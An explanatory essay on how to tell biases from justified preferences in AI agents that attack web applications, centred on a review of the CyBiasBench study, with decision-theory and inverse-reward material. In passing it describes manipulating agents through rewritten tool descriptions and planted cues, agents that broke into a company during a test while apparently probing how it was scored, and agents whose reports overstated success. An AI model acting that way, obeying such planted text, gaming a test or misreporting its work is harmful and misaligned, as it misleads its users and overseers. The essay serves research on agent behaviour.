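# Cognitive Biases and the Choices of AI Agents Under Adversarial Pressure

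## Preferences, heuristics and biases in agents that face an opponent

*CyBiasBench* (Lim, Ju and colleagues, 2026) found that different AI agents spread their attacks differently, even with the same tools and the same web applications to attack. Favouring one course of action is not a bias if there is a good reason for it, even when it resembles one of the many biases named in psychology. Telling biases from justified preferences requires some vocabulary from psychology, a little decision theory, and an idea of how these agents choose their actions.

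### How an agent chooses its next action

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An LLM agent is such a model connected to tools, and it chooses actions one after another to carry out a task. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent and one of the agents that Lim and colleagues tested.

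The harness, which is the software around the model, assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, details of the environment (the current folder and the agent's permissions) and the user's request. The model responds with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the prompt, and the model responds to the longer prompt. The cycle repeats until the model responds without requesting a tool. For example, an agent testing a web shop for weaknesses might start by fetching the front page. Once it has the page's text, it has to choose its next action, such as trying the login form or the search box, and this section is about choices of that kind.

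The model can act in this loop without listing its options and comparing them. In *Large language model psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) write the basic operation as a conditional probability, P(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎), which is the chance of each possible next word or word-piece given all the text before it. The software either takes the most probable one or draws at random according to the probabilities. A leaning towards one kind of attack therefore means that the words leading to that attack are more probable. When the software draws at random, the same agent can act differently on two runs from an identical prompt, so a single session is weak evidence of a leaning.

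Earlier failures can affect the next choice only through the prompt, and the prompt has a maximum length. Bolin explains that when a Codex session grows too long, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version. An agent that repeats a failed attack late in a session may therefore no longer have the full record of the failure in its prompt. Codex also includes separate instructions for different models, so an observer sees the combined behaviour of a model and a harness.

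### What turns a preference into a bias

A systematic preference is a repeated tendency to choose some actions over others. For example, a person with a ring of ten keys might always try the nearest key first when faced with a locked door. Anyone can establish this preference by watching the person at enough doors, without judging whether it is good or bad. The habit is also a heuristic, a simple rule for choosing that leaves out some of the available information, such as the shape of the keyhole or the maker's name on the lock. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011), in *Heuristic decision making*, write that heuristics can be "conscious or unconscious". The term is therefore easier to apply to software, because it doesn't imply that anyone adopted the rule on purpose.

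Whether trying the nearest key first is a good habit depends on what the lock reveals about its key. If each of the ten keys is equally likely to fit, any order takes five and a half tries on average, and starting with the nearest key saves some reaching. But suppose the lock bears a maker's name, and so do two of the keys, one of which fits. If those two hang at random places on the ring, starting with them takes one and a half tries on average, while nearest-first still takes five and a half, or four more per door. In the dark, nearest-first is again as good as any other order, because nobody can read the name.

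Each of these judgments depends on a normative standard, which is a rule for what the chooser should have done given the goal, the information and the budget. In the example, the rule is to open the door in as few tries as possible. If the goal were to open it quietly, a different order of tries might be better.

A bias is a systematic departure from such a standard. A single bad guess is not a bias, and a steady habit counts as one only once someone has stated a standard and shown that the habit falls short of it. A cognitive bias is a bias in judgement, as when the person at the door overestimates the chance that the nearest key will fit. If the person knows which key is right but still reaches for the nearest one, the bias is behavioural, because it lies in what they do.

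Researchers mostly test the judgement of LLMs with questions. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an LLM cognitive bias as a systematic, reproducible deviation from the correct answer in tasks where that answer can be computed. The paper puts each question to the model twice, once with a possible trigger for the bias and once without, and measures the difference between the two responses. In one example, the model estimates how common a disease is after reading an irrelevant high number, and the paper compares this estimate with one made after a low number.

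An agent halfway through an attack is harder to judge than one answering a questionnaire, because it produces an action instead of an estimate, and usually nobody knows the best next action. Inferring a judgement from an action alone is also risky, since many different estimates could lead to the same command. Lim and colleagues use the term "attack-selection bias", but under the definitions above they measured a systematic preference. It may also turn out to be a bias once there is a standard to compare it with.

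### Where "heuristics and biases" comes from

In *Judgment under uncertainty*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1974) argued that people estimating something uncertain rely on a few simple rules, or heuristics, which are "quite useful" in general but sometimes lead to biases, or "severe and systematic errors". Their first example is that people judge an object to be nearer when it looks sharper. This rule is partly valid, because the farther objects in any one scene do look less sharp. But people also rely on it when visibility changes, so they tend to overestimate distances in poor visibility, when all contours blur, and underestimate them in very clear air.

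The abstract of *Judgment under Uncertainty* lists three heuristics. People judge whether something belongs to a class by how much it resembles the class (representativeness). They judge how frequent something is by the instances that come to mind (availability), and they estimate a number by adjusting from a number they already have (anchoring).

One experiment on representativeness shows how a normative standard works. Subjects read short personality sketches, supposedly a random sample from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and estimated the probability that each sketch described an engineer. Some subjects heard that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others heard the reverse. Under Bayes' rule, which combines background frequencies with new evidence, the odds that a sketch describes an engineer equal the background odds multiplied by the weight of the evidence in the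 sketch. All subjects read the same sketches, so that weight cancels out when the two sets of odds are compared. The odds should therefore have been about 5.44 times as high (7/3 divided by 3/7) among subjects who heard there were 70 engineers.

In fact both sets of subjects gave essentially the same probabilities. They understood proportions, since they correctly answered 0.7 and 0.3 when they had no sketch. But when they had a sketch that contained no useful information, they answered 0.5, whichever proportion they had heard. The experimenters could show the error without knowing the right answer for any single sketch, because they only needed to know how much the answers should change when one condition changed. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to study agents in settings that have no answer key.

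Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) replied in *Homo Heuristicus* that a simple rule can beat a more elaborate method if it suits its surroundings well enough. Averaged over 20 studies, a rule that uses only the first useful clue predicted better than multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs all the clues. They argued that researchers should find out where a given rule succeeds and where it fails. Researchers still disagree about which standard to apply.

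### Three forms of adversarial pressure

An agent is under adversarial pressure when another party gains from its bad choices. That party may be defending a system, arranging the options to mislead the agent, or playing against it and learning from its moves.

In the simplest case, a web application's defences do not change while an agent attacks it. A poor habit then wastes the agent's attempts and may lead to its discovery. How the agent should divide its attempts among types of attack depends on the target. If an application accepts no files from its users, file upload attacks are of little use, however well they worked elsewhere.

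Agents often choose among tools from several suppliers, with little to go on beyond each tool's name and description. *ToolTweak* (2025) tested what happens when an outsider rewrites the name and description of one tool to attract the agent. A random choice would have picked the altered tool 20 per cent of the time. An agent running on a DeepSeek model picked it about 60 per cent of the time, while agents on Gemini and Llama models mostly stayed between 20 and 40 per cent. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the differences between them matter more than the exact figures.

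*Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) tests agents that recommend one of several items when someone has planted cues to sway the choice, and compares their accuracy with and without the cues. Extra training on synthetic examples made the models far more resistant to the cues. In some cases, the trained models were more accurate with the cues present than the original models were without them. Someone malicious could use similar training to build a preference into a model.

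If a planted cue carries no information about quality, adding it should not change the agent's choice. The experimenter can check this by running the same choice with and without the cue.

Defenders can mislead attackers in the same way, so the two kinds of pressure can occur together. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, reports an experiment with human attackers in a simulated network. When attackers saw what they expected, they concentrated on alternative targets that fitted the expectation and didn't look for evidence of deception.

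An opponent who learns can exploit patterns in an agent's past choices. Take the ring of ten unlabeled keys again, and suppose a landlord wants to keep the tenant out for as long as possible. Always starting with the nearest key does no harm when the keys are in random order, and the tenant needs five and a half tries on average. But a landlord who notices the habit can put the right key at the far end, so that every door takes ten tries. If the tenant shuffles the ring before each search, the average returns to five and a half, wherever the landlord puts the right key.

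Some tests of AI agents include a live opponent. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) has contests in which agents must protect vulnerable systems while they attack an adversary. But a live opponent may not learn from the agent's choices. To study learning, an experimenter needs repeated rounds in which the opponent can observe those choices, and a record of whether the opponent changes its play because of them.

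### The bandit task

Researchers often study repeated choice with a simple task called the bandit task, after "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A player faces several machines, each with its own unknown chance of paying out. In every round the player picks one machine and sees what it pays, but not what the others would have paid. The player tries to collect as much as possible in a limited number of rounds. This is difficult because playing the machine that looks best so far uses up a round that could have tested whether another is better.

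Suppose there are three options, which succeed 10, 30 and 50 per cent of the time, and 100 rounds. A player who knew these figures would choose the third option every time and expect 50 successes. The reward lost by comparison with this best policy is called regret. If μ* is the average reward of the best option and μ(aₜ) that of the option chosen in round t, then over T rounds

regret = T·μ* − Σₜ μ(aₜ).

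A player who divides the 100 rounds evenly among the three options expects 30 successes, which is a regret of 20. A player who always chooses the middle option also expects 30 and has the same regret, while a player who always chooses the best option has none. Any measure of how concentrated a player's choices are gives these last two players the same score, so a strong preference alone is not evidence of a mistake.

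Some regret is also unavoidable, since the player doesn't know the figures at the start. If the player tries each option once, there is a 15 per cent chance that the best one fails while the middle one succeeds (0.5 × 0.3). A player who then sticks with whatever worked first will never discover the error. A more careful player tests the best option again, but uses up a few rounds on worse options while learning which is best. A fair standard for an agent is therefore a good learner that starts out knowing as little and has the same number of rounds. The number of rounds matters because exploring becomes less useful as the end approaches and has no use in the last round.

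An attack loosely resembles a bandit task in which each option is an attack family, a broad class of attack such as database injection or file upload, and the reward is a successful attempt. In the basic task, choosing one option does not affect the others, whereas an attacker who gets past a login page may reach parts of the application where other attacks become possible. An action that only gathers information may bring no reward and still be the best way to begin. A defender who reacts also changes the odds of success during the session. Theorists have a separate version of the task for this, the adversarial bandit, in which an opponent may set the rewards. They usually compare performance in that version with the single option that would have done best over the whole run.

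An agent that keeps favouring one kind of attack raises three separate questions: how to measure the preference, whether it is a mistake, and whether it resembles the biases that psychologists have found in people. The agent may be right to favour that attack heavily, and if it is wrong, its mistake may be one that no person would make. Ye and colleagues conclude from their review that LLMs show biases "superficially similar" to human ones, including anchoring. They mean patterns in the models' output, and make no claim about a mental state behind them.

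## How the attack choices of AI agents are measured

To find out which attacks an agent prefers, researchers have to let it attack the same applications many times without telling it what to try, and count how often it uses each type of attack. Lim and colleagues did this in 180 of their 630 sessions. In the other 450, the prompt told the agent to focus on one type of attack, so those sessions measure how well it follows instructions more than which attacks it prefers.

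### The 180 free-choice sessions

The five agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic), GPT-5.2 Codex (OpenAI), Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google), Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) and GLM 5.1 (Zhipu AI). Newer models have superseded all five. By August 2026, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) were testing Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2 in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* The results below describe five agents from the first half of 2026, and Lim and colleagues warn against treating them as a stable ranking. Here, a name such as "Claude" or "Gemini" means the model together with its harness.

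Every agent attacked three web applications on an isolated network. OWASP Juice Shop is a practice web shop deliberately built with a wide range of weaknesses. MLflow 2.9.2 is real software for managing machine-learning projects. It has publicly documented flaws, but only some types of attack can work on it. Lim and colleagues built the third application, Vuln-Shop, and ran it with its weaknesses open.

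In every prompt, Lim and colleagues described an authorised security test and told the agent to use its own judgement. They varied two features of the prompts. Guided prompts listed ten types of attack, while unguided prompts listed none. Structured prompts required a log with one line per action, while unstructured prompts required only a summary table at the end. Combining these features gave four prompts. Each of the five agents attacked each of the three applications three times with each prompt, for a total of 180 sessions, or 36 per agent. The agent decided when to stop, so sessions could differ considerably in length.

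The guided and unguided prompts differ in the list of attacks, and only the guided ones explicitly forbid the agent to touch other systems. If an agent behaves differently with a guided prompt, this warning may be part of the reason.

### From web traffic to attack families

An agent's own report is a poor record of what it tried. Lim and colleagues found that the agents' final tables often did not match their traffic. For example, an agent might claim success on a request that the server had answered with an error. They therefore used a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the application, passes on each web request and keeps a copy.

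Fixed rules then sort the requests into ten attack families. Of these, 101 come from the OWASP Core Rule Set, a public collection of patterns for recognising attacks in web traffic, and another 66 cover attacks and pages that the first 101 handle poorly. When a request matches several families, tie-breaking rules pick one. The sorting doesn't use a language model, so the same traffic always gets the same labels.

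Three of the families are injection attacks, in which the attacker hides instructions in ordinary input: database injection, script injection (aimed at another visitor's browser) and command injection (aimed at the server's operating system). Path traversal accesses files outside the permitted folder, authentication bypass gets around the login, and a sixth family changes an identifier to access another user's records. Two more are kinds of request forgery, one that makes the server fetch an address and one that makes a logged-in user's browser send a request. The ninth family is file upload, and the tenth is information disclosure, in which the attacker looks for settings, source code or folders that the application should not reveal.

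Requests that match none of the rules are labelled "others" and do not count as attempts. Most of them load pages and images, but some are reconnaissance, in which the agent gathers information without sending anything that resembles an attack. Reconnaissance may be a large part of what an agent chooses to do. When Milner and colleagues classified the steps six newer models took on a set of security puzzles, 52 per cent were reconnaissance.

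To check whether the families are clear enough to use, three security experts independently labelled 500 requests, sampled across agents, applications and families. Lim and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For the three pairs of experts, kappa ranged from 0.83 to 0.91, with a mean of 0.87. If two experts would agree on 10 per cent of requests by chance, a kappa of 0.87 means that they agreed on about 88 per cent. So trained people apply the ten families consistently. However, the paper does not report the accuracy of the rules, meaning how often they chose the label that the experts settled on.

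### Selection rate, entropy and divergence

Each request counts as one attempt. A family's selection rate is the number of attempts in that family divided by the number of attempts in all ten families. A session's largest share is the highest selection rate in that session. It measures how heavily the agent relied on one family, whichever family that was.

Entropy takes all ten families into account. If pᵢ is the selection rate of family i, then

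H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

and families with no attempts add nothing. Suppose a session has 40 attempts: 20 at database injection, 10 at information disclosure, 5 at authentication bypass and 5 at file upload. The selection rates are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so

H = (1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/8 × 3) + (1/8 × 3) = 1.75 bits.

An even split over the same four families would give 2 bits, and an even split over all ten would give 3.32.

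Entropy ignores which families an agent favours. An agent that makes nine-tenths of its attempts at database injection and one-tenth at file upload has the same entropy as an agent that does the reverse. To compare the actual mixtures, Lim and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two mixtures p and q with average m, it equals

JSD(p, q) = H(m) − ½[H(p) + H(q)].

The divergence is the entropy added by blending the two mixtures. If they are identical, blending adds none and the divergence is 0. If they have no family in common, the divergence is 1, with logarithms to base 2 as in the entropy formula.

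For scale, an agent that splits its attempts 50–50 between two families is 0.049 away from one that splits them 75–25. An agent that switches from 75–25 to 25–75 moves by 0.19.

### What the agents chose

The agents differed in which family they used most and in how widely they spread their attempts. The first three columns of figures are averages over each agent's 36 sessions. The last column gives the most common family across all of the agent's requests.

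| Agent | Entropy (bits) | Families tried per session | Largest share in a session | Favourite family over all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.607 | 7.78 | 32.1% | information disclosure (25.3%) |
| Kimi | 2.376 | 7.19 | 34.5% | database injection (23.9%) |
| GLM | 2.202 | 7.67 | 45.2% | authentication bypass (21.6%) |
| Codex | 1.652 | 4.06 | 50.7% | information disclosure (31.5%) |
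| Gemini | 1.122 | 3.11 | 66.6% | database injection (22.7%) |

Claude's entropy was about that of an agent using six families equally, and Gemini's was close to that of an agent using two equally. GLM tried almost as many families per session as Claude, but its most-used family had a much larger share, so it concentrated on one family and used the others only lightly.

The differences in entropy between agents are very unlikely to be due to chance. Lim and colleagues ranked all 180 sessions by entropy and compared the agents' ranks with a Kruskal–Wallis test. If the agents were alike, the probability of differences this large would be about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. The size of the effect is more informative than this probability. Differences between agents account for roughly 43 per cent of the variation in the entropy ranks and 56 per cent for the number of families tried, but only 5 per cent for the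 success rate.

Session length may explain part of the gap in entropy. A session with three attempts cannot exceed 1.58 bits, even if each attempt goes to a different family. If Gemini tended to stop early, that alone would keep its entropy low. The paper does not compare the agents' attempts per session. Others could check this, because the released data include the count for every session.

### Do the differences survive a change of prompt?

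An agent's mix of attacks could depend on its prompt as well as on the agent itself, so Lim and colleagues measured both effects. They pooled each agent's sessions by prompt feature (guided, unguided, structured, unstructured) and measured how far each pool diverged from the agent's own average. The mean divergence was 0.0379. They then compared the agents' overall mixes pair by pair, and the mean divergence over the ten pairs was 0.0543. They concluded that the mix of attacks depends less on the prompt than on the agent.

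The two figures are not quite comparable, because one measures distance from an average and the other distance between pairs. Suppose an agent splits its attempts 50–50 with one prompt and 75–25 with another. The two splits are 0.049 apart, but each is about 0.012 from their average. Measuring from an average therefore makes the prompts look less important.

The agents' figure can be estimated on the same basis. For mixtures that are close together, the divergence behaves roughly like a squared distance, and for five points the mean squared distance from the centre is two-fifths of the mean squared distance between pairs. That would put the agents about 0.022 from their common average, which is below 0.0379. But each prompt pool contains 18 sessions while each agent's mixture is based on 36, and smaller pools vary more by chance, so the comparison doesn't settle whether prompts or agents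 matter more.

The agents also differed in how steady their choices were. On a second measure, which takes the four prompts separately, the mean divergence from the agent's own average was 0.0067 for GLM, 0.0114 for Claude, 0.0117 for Kimi, 0.0338 for Codex and 0.0654 for Gemini. The claim that preferences persist whatever the prompt therefore fits GLM, Claude and Kimi well and Gemini poorly.

A permutation test gives stronger evidence that the agents differ. Lim and colleagues grouped the sessions by application and prompt, with 15 sessions in each group, three per agent. If the agents all chose attacks in the same way, the agent labels within a group would be interchangeable. The researchers shuffled the labels within each group, recalculated the mean divergence between agents, and repeated this 5,000 times.

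Shuffling the agents' names 5,000 times gave a mean of 0.015 and a maximum of 0.038. The real value, 0.0543, was higher than every shuffled result (p = 0.0002). Names were only shuffled between sessions with the same application and prompt, so neither the application nor the prompt can explain the result. The shuffled mean is also a better baseline than zero, because five identical agents would still have appeared to differ by about 0.015.

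Lim and colleagues also trained a program to identify the agent from the ten selection rates of a single session. The program was right in 65 per cent of sessions, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. It recognised GLM best and Kimi worst. It most often confused Kimi with Claude, the two agents with the widest spread of attacks.

The program guessed which agent produced each session after training on the other 179. Those usually included two other sessions by the same agent on the same application with the same prompt. The 65 per cent result therefore shows that the program can recognise agents in familiar conditions, but nobody has shown that it could recognise them on an application missing from its training data.

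Other researchers have identified agents from their actions in different settings. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) identifies the model behind a browsing agent from traces such as clicks and scrolls. In *Say Shibboleth* (2026), Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues picked the right model out of 15 about 90 per cent of the time from the traces that attacking agents left on a target. Their method partly relies on getting the agent to state its model's name, so this figure is not comparable with the 65 per cent.

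### The target matters more than the agent

The most important limit on these findings is that an agent's mixture of attacks differed more between applications than it did from other agents' mixtures. In an appendix, Lim and colleagues compared each agent's mixture on one application with its mixture on another and found a mean divergence of 0.217, four times the 0.0543 between agents. The divergence between applications was 0.176 to 0.190 for Claude, Codex, Gemini and Kimi, and 0.359 for GLM.

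Part of that fourfold gap comes from pooling. The figure of 0.0543 combines all three applications before comparing the agents, and differences that point in opposite directions on two applications can cancel out. The same appendix also compares the agents on one application at a time:

| Application | Divergence between prompts | Divergence between agents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juice Shop | 0.0831 | 0.0378 | 0.45 |
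| MLflow | 0.0717 | 0.0991 | 1.38 |
| Vuln-Shop | 0.0632 | 0.1442 | 2.28 |

The three agent figures average 0.094, so changing the application still moves an agent more than twice as far as the typical distance between two agents on the same application.

Some of this change is to be expected, since MLflow lacks some of Juice Shop's weaknesses and a sensible attacker adjusts to the target.

The agents made nearly the same choices on Juice Shop, where even the two that differed most were only 0.063 apart. The prompt had more influence than the agent (a ratio of 0.45). Lim and colleagues suggest that the shop's textbook weaknesses lead every agent to choose the same attack families. This is plausible, but three applications are too few to test it. If it is right, agents should differ more on targets with less typical weaknesses, which an experiment with a dozen varied applications could check.

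The ratios have the weakness already described, because the prompt column again measures distance from an average. The gap is wide on Vuln-Shop, but on MLflow it is small enough that a like-for-like comparison might close or reverse it.

In the appendix, Lim and colleagues accordingly narrow their claim to agents attacking the same target. They say that these agents spread their attacks differently, and that neither the wording of the prompt nor the success rates of the attack families fully accounts for the difference. The evidence for this claim is good on Vuln-Shop, fair on MLflow and weak on Juice Shop. They do not claim that an agent carries a fixed mixture of attacks from one target to the next. The abstract is broader, describing each agent as favouring a narrow set of families "regardless of prompt variations" without mentioning the effect of the target.

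Milner and colleagues cite the benchmark for the broader claim that agents concentrate on a few attack families regardless of the prompt. Their own results are closer to those in the appendix. They examined 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 security puzzles, all in one harness, and recorded whether each attempt advanced steadily towards a successful attack, went back and forth, or made no net progress.

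The path an attack took had little to do with the model. The association between the two, measured by Cramér's V on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.08 or 0.10, depending on which of two AI judges labelled the steps. The associations with the puzzle's category and with the collection it came from were about three times as strong. Here too, the task shaped the agents' behaviour more than the model did, although this is not a replication, because the path of an attack is different from the choice of family.

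### One decision, many requests

All these measures count requests, but an agent decides which commands to run. The difference matters because Lim and colleagues gave every agent the same security tools, including automated scanners, and one command to start a scanner can send hundreds of requests.

Suppose an agent makes ten decisions in a session, one for each attack family. For nine of them it sends a single request by hand, and for the tenth it starts a database injection scanner that sends 300. The agent's decisions are spread evenly, with a selection rate of 10 per cent for every family and an entropy of 3.32 bits. But 97 per cent of its requests are database injection, so counting requests instead of decisions lowers its entropy to 0.28 bits, far below even Gemini's average.

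Lim and colleagues correct for only part of this problem. They average entropy and largest share over sessions, weighting each session equally, so that one session with many requests cannot dominate the result. This does not correct for a burst within a session, and the researchers describe no step to merge a scanner's requests into one attempt. The problem affects the favourite families even more, because they are calculated from pooled requests and a few long scans could determine them.

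The agents' favourite attack families are ones in which bursts of requests are likely. The shared tools include one that automates database injection, the favourite of Kimi and Gemini, and others that search for exposed files and folders, which would tend to produce requests in the information disclosure family, the favourite of Claude and Codex. This is only suggestive, because it is equally possible that the agents chose these attacks repeatedly, one request at a time.

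Some evidence suggests that scans did not fill most sessions. The rate at which agents switched to a different family right after a failed attempt, averaged over sessions, ranged from 42 per cent for Gemini to 65 per cent for Codex. A session that was mostly one long database scan would have a rate near zero. But an average over sessions reveals little about the few longest ones, which carry the most weight in the pooled favourites.

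The permutation test is more reliable than the findings about which attacks each agent favours. It moves whole sessions from one agent to another, so a burst of 300 requests stays together and is not counted as 300 independent choices. The test still supports the finding that the agents produce different traffic, but the reason for the difference remains unclear. Two agents might choose the same kinds of attack equally often, but if one used a scanner and the other worked by hand, the measures would show a difference in attack selection when the real difference was in the choice of tools.

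The right unit depends on the purpose. A defender watching a server sees requests, and their volume itself helps in recognising an attacker. A study of preferences needs a unit closer to the decision, such as the command. Milner and colleagues use a unit of this kind, counting each tool call as one step. A reanalysis of the 180 sessions could merge consecutive requests that belong to the same family and go to the same page. The released traces record the order of the requests but not their times, so bursts are harder to identify.

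Lim and colleagues estimate that rerunning all 630 sessions would take weeks and several thousand dollars, while recalculating the published figures from the released data takes about a minute. No independent replication appears to have come out by early October 2026.

The unit of counting also matters for two of Gemini's figures that seem to conflict. In an average session, 66.6 per cent of its attempts fell in one family, yet its most common family overall accounts for only 22.7 per cent of its requests. Both figures can be right if the dominant family changes from session to session. For example, three sessions of 100 attempts each might have 67 attempts at database injection in the first, 67 at script injection in the second and 67 at information disclosure in the third, with the remaining 33 going to a different minor family each time. The largest share would be 67 per cent in every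 session, but no family would exceed 22.3 per cent (67 of 300) of all attempts.

Differences in session length can widen the gap further. A session with four attempts, all in one family, counts as much towards the 66.6 per cent as any other session, but adds almost nothing to the pooled requests. The two published figures are not enough to work out how much each cause contributes.

Gemini tended to concentrate on one attack family at a time, and that family varied, so either way it would be misleading to say it strongly preferred database injection. Claude's two figures, 32.1 and 25.3 per cent, are much closer together than Gemini's, as they would be for an agent that used a similar broad mixture of attacks each time.

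## What makes a preference a bias rather than an optimal choice

Gemini's habit of concentrating on one attack family in each session looks wasteful beside Claude's broad mixture, but neither pattern is a mistake in itself. Anyone who calls one of them a bias needs an argument like this:

1. The agent is pursuing a goal, G.
2. Given the agent's information and budget, action A serves G best.
3. The agent regularly chooses something other than A.
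4. These departures are not noise.
5. Therefore the agent is biased.

The conclusion follows from the premises by the definition of a bias. But every premise is open to objections, some of which are hard to answer. Refuting a premise shows only that the bias is unproven, not that the agent chose well.

### Behaviour alone does not reveal the goal

An agent that opens every attack with database injection, whatever the website, may be trying to find weaknesses and doing it badly, or it may be pursuing a different goal well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observing an agent's behavior can't show which explanation is right without further assumptions.

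We can split an agent's behaviour into a goal and a way of pursuing it. The goal is a reward function R, which gives the value of every action in every situation. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, a complete rule for what to do in each situation. All of the agent's skill and errors belong to the planner. A planner and a reward function together explain the agent's behaviour if p(R) = π, where π is the policy the agent follows.

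The observer knows π and wants to recover p and R. However, one possible planner ignores the reward function and produces π regardless. Combined with this planner, any goal at all fits the behaviour, so the behaviour rules out no goal. Armstrong and Mindermann give three pairs that fit any policy:

| Goal | Planner | What this implies about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| None: every action is worth 0 | Follows a fixed rule, whatever the goal | It makes no mistakes, because nothing is at stake |
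| To do what it does: the action it takes is worth 1, any other 0 | Takes the action with the highest value | It is perfectly rational |
| To avoid what it does: the action it takes is worth −1, any other 0 | Takes the action with the lowest value | It is wrong every time |

All three pairs predict the same action in every situation, so watching the agent on more websites would not distinguish them. If the observer could assume that the agent never makes mistakes, watching it in new environments would help, because each one would rule out some goals.

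Preferring the simplest explanation that fits doesn't rule out these explanations, absurd as they look. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Any pair that explains the behaviour also generates it, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The three absurd pairs come close to this minimum because each adds only a short instruction to the description of the behaviour.

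A sensible explanation, such as "the agent wants to find weaknesses but overrates database injection", needs more detail than an absurd one, because it has to specify how much the agent overrates the attack and on which websites. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, which seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A full account of those shoppers would have to include this difference and many like it. A preference for simple explanations therefore leads to the absurd ones. It also can't separate a sensible goal from its opposite, because reversing both the goal and the planner takes one short instruction and leaves the behaviour unchanged.

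This part of the argument is less secure than the proof that any goal can fit an agent's behavior. It assumes a programming language that can express the few necessary operations briefly. The claim that sensible explanations are longer is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support informally, for instance with evidence that people disagree about which choices are rational.

To infer an agent's goal, an observer needs normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. One common assumption is that an agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of the action's value, so it usually picks good actions but sometimes makes mistakes. This works if the mistakes are random, but it leads the observer to mistake a systematic error for a preference. If an agent picks the worse of two attacks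 75 per cent of the time, the observer will infer from the three-to-one odds that the agent values that attack more, by ln 3 or about 1.1. Other researchers have assumed a specific error, such as short-sighted planning, and estimated its size together with the goal.

An observer can also look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think she will win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think from his confident play that he has the better hand. Both of these opposite goals lead her to call. If Alice were a program, her code could reveal whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, provided that a variable named "cards" really stood for cards.

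An AI agent's written reasoning can serve the same purpose, with a similar caveat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the messages and reasoning of OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

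In most experiments, the researcher assigns the goal and can judge the agent against it without knowing what the agent is actually pursuing. The result may show that the agent serves its user badly, which is often all the user needs to know. But it does not show that the agent misjudged anything, because the agent may have been pursuing a different goal.

The assigned goal must also be precise. The free-choice prompts of Lim and colleagues could be read as asking for one working attack, in which case an agent has reason to concentrate on a promising family, or for a full survey, in which case it has reason to try all ten families.

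### Four standards for the best action

People who agree on the goal can still disagree about which action serves it best. The least demanding standard for judging their choice is coherence, which requires that an agent's judgements and choices don't contradict one another. An agent is incoherent if it rates a website more likely to have both a weak login page and an exposed folder than to have a weak login page. An experimenter can test coherence without knowing the correct answers, as Tversky and Kahneman did with the engineers and lawyers. But a coherent agent can still be wrong, for example by consistently overrating a hopeless attack.

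Expected utility is stricter. The agent should choose the action a with the highest value of

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) · u(o),

where P(o | a) is the probability that the action leads to outcome o, and u(o) is how good that outcome is for the agent's goal. This standard ignores the effort of working out the answer. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) calls it a "behaviorist" notion of rationality, because it judges the action and not the way the agent arrived at it.

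Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, judge the method of choosing instead. Among the methods that an agent is able to run, the resource-rational one has the highest value of

expected utility of the result − expected cost of running the method.

Resource-rational analysis takes into account the time and computing capacity that an agent could have used for something else. It has been used to study the human mind, but the idea of an optimal program for limited hardware came from AI research. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) presents it as an approach to both human and artificial cognition.

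Gigerenzer, Todd and others developed the idea of ecological rationality, in which a simple rule is judged by whether it suits the environment where someone uses it. The idea goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that it can be rational to take the first option that is good enough. Lieder and Griffiths give the example of a person who wants to win at least $5 and can choose among seven gambles. If the second gamble pays at least $5.50 whatever happens, the person can take it without looking at the other five.

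The same habit can be a bias under one of these standards and not under another. Suppose an agent always starts with database injection. On nine websites in ten, database injection is worth 5 and file upload is worth nothing. On the tenth, file upload is worth 5 and database injection is worth nothing. The agent could tell which kind of website it faces from the front page, which is already in its prompt, but the computing time this takes would reduce its payoff by 1.

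The habit is coherent as long as the agent's judgements agree with one another. By the standard of expected utility, it is a mistake on one website in ten, because the agent already has the information that file upload is better there. Under resource rationality it is not a mistake, because the habit earns 4.5 on average (0.9 × 5), while an agent that interprets every front page earns 4 (5 − 1).

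The habit is also ecologically rational among these websites, but not everywhere. If the two kinds of website were equally common, the habit would earn 2.5 and interpreting the page would still earn 4. Interpreting the page would then also be the resource-rational choice.

These last two approaches differ in why they think a simple rule succeeds. Lieder and Griffiths mostly explain simple rules as giving up some accuracy to save effort. But the simple rule that Gigerenzer and Brighton described was more accurate than regression on average, so it would have been the better choice even if computation had required no effort. Lieder and Griffiths can also account for such cases, because one of their formulas averages over all the environments that fit the agent's limited information, and a simple rule may do best on that average.

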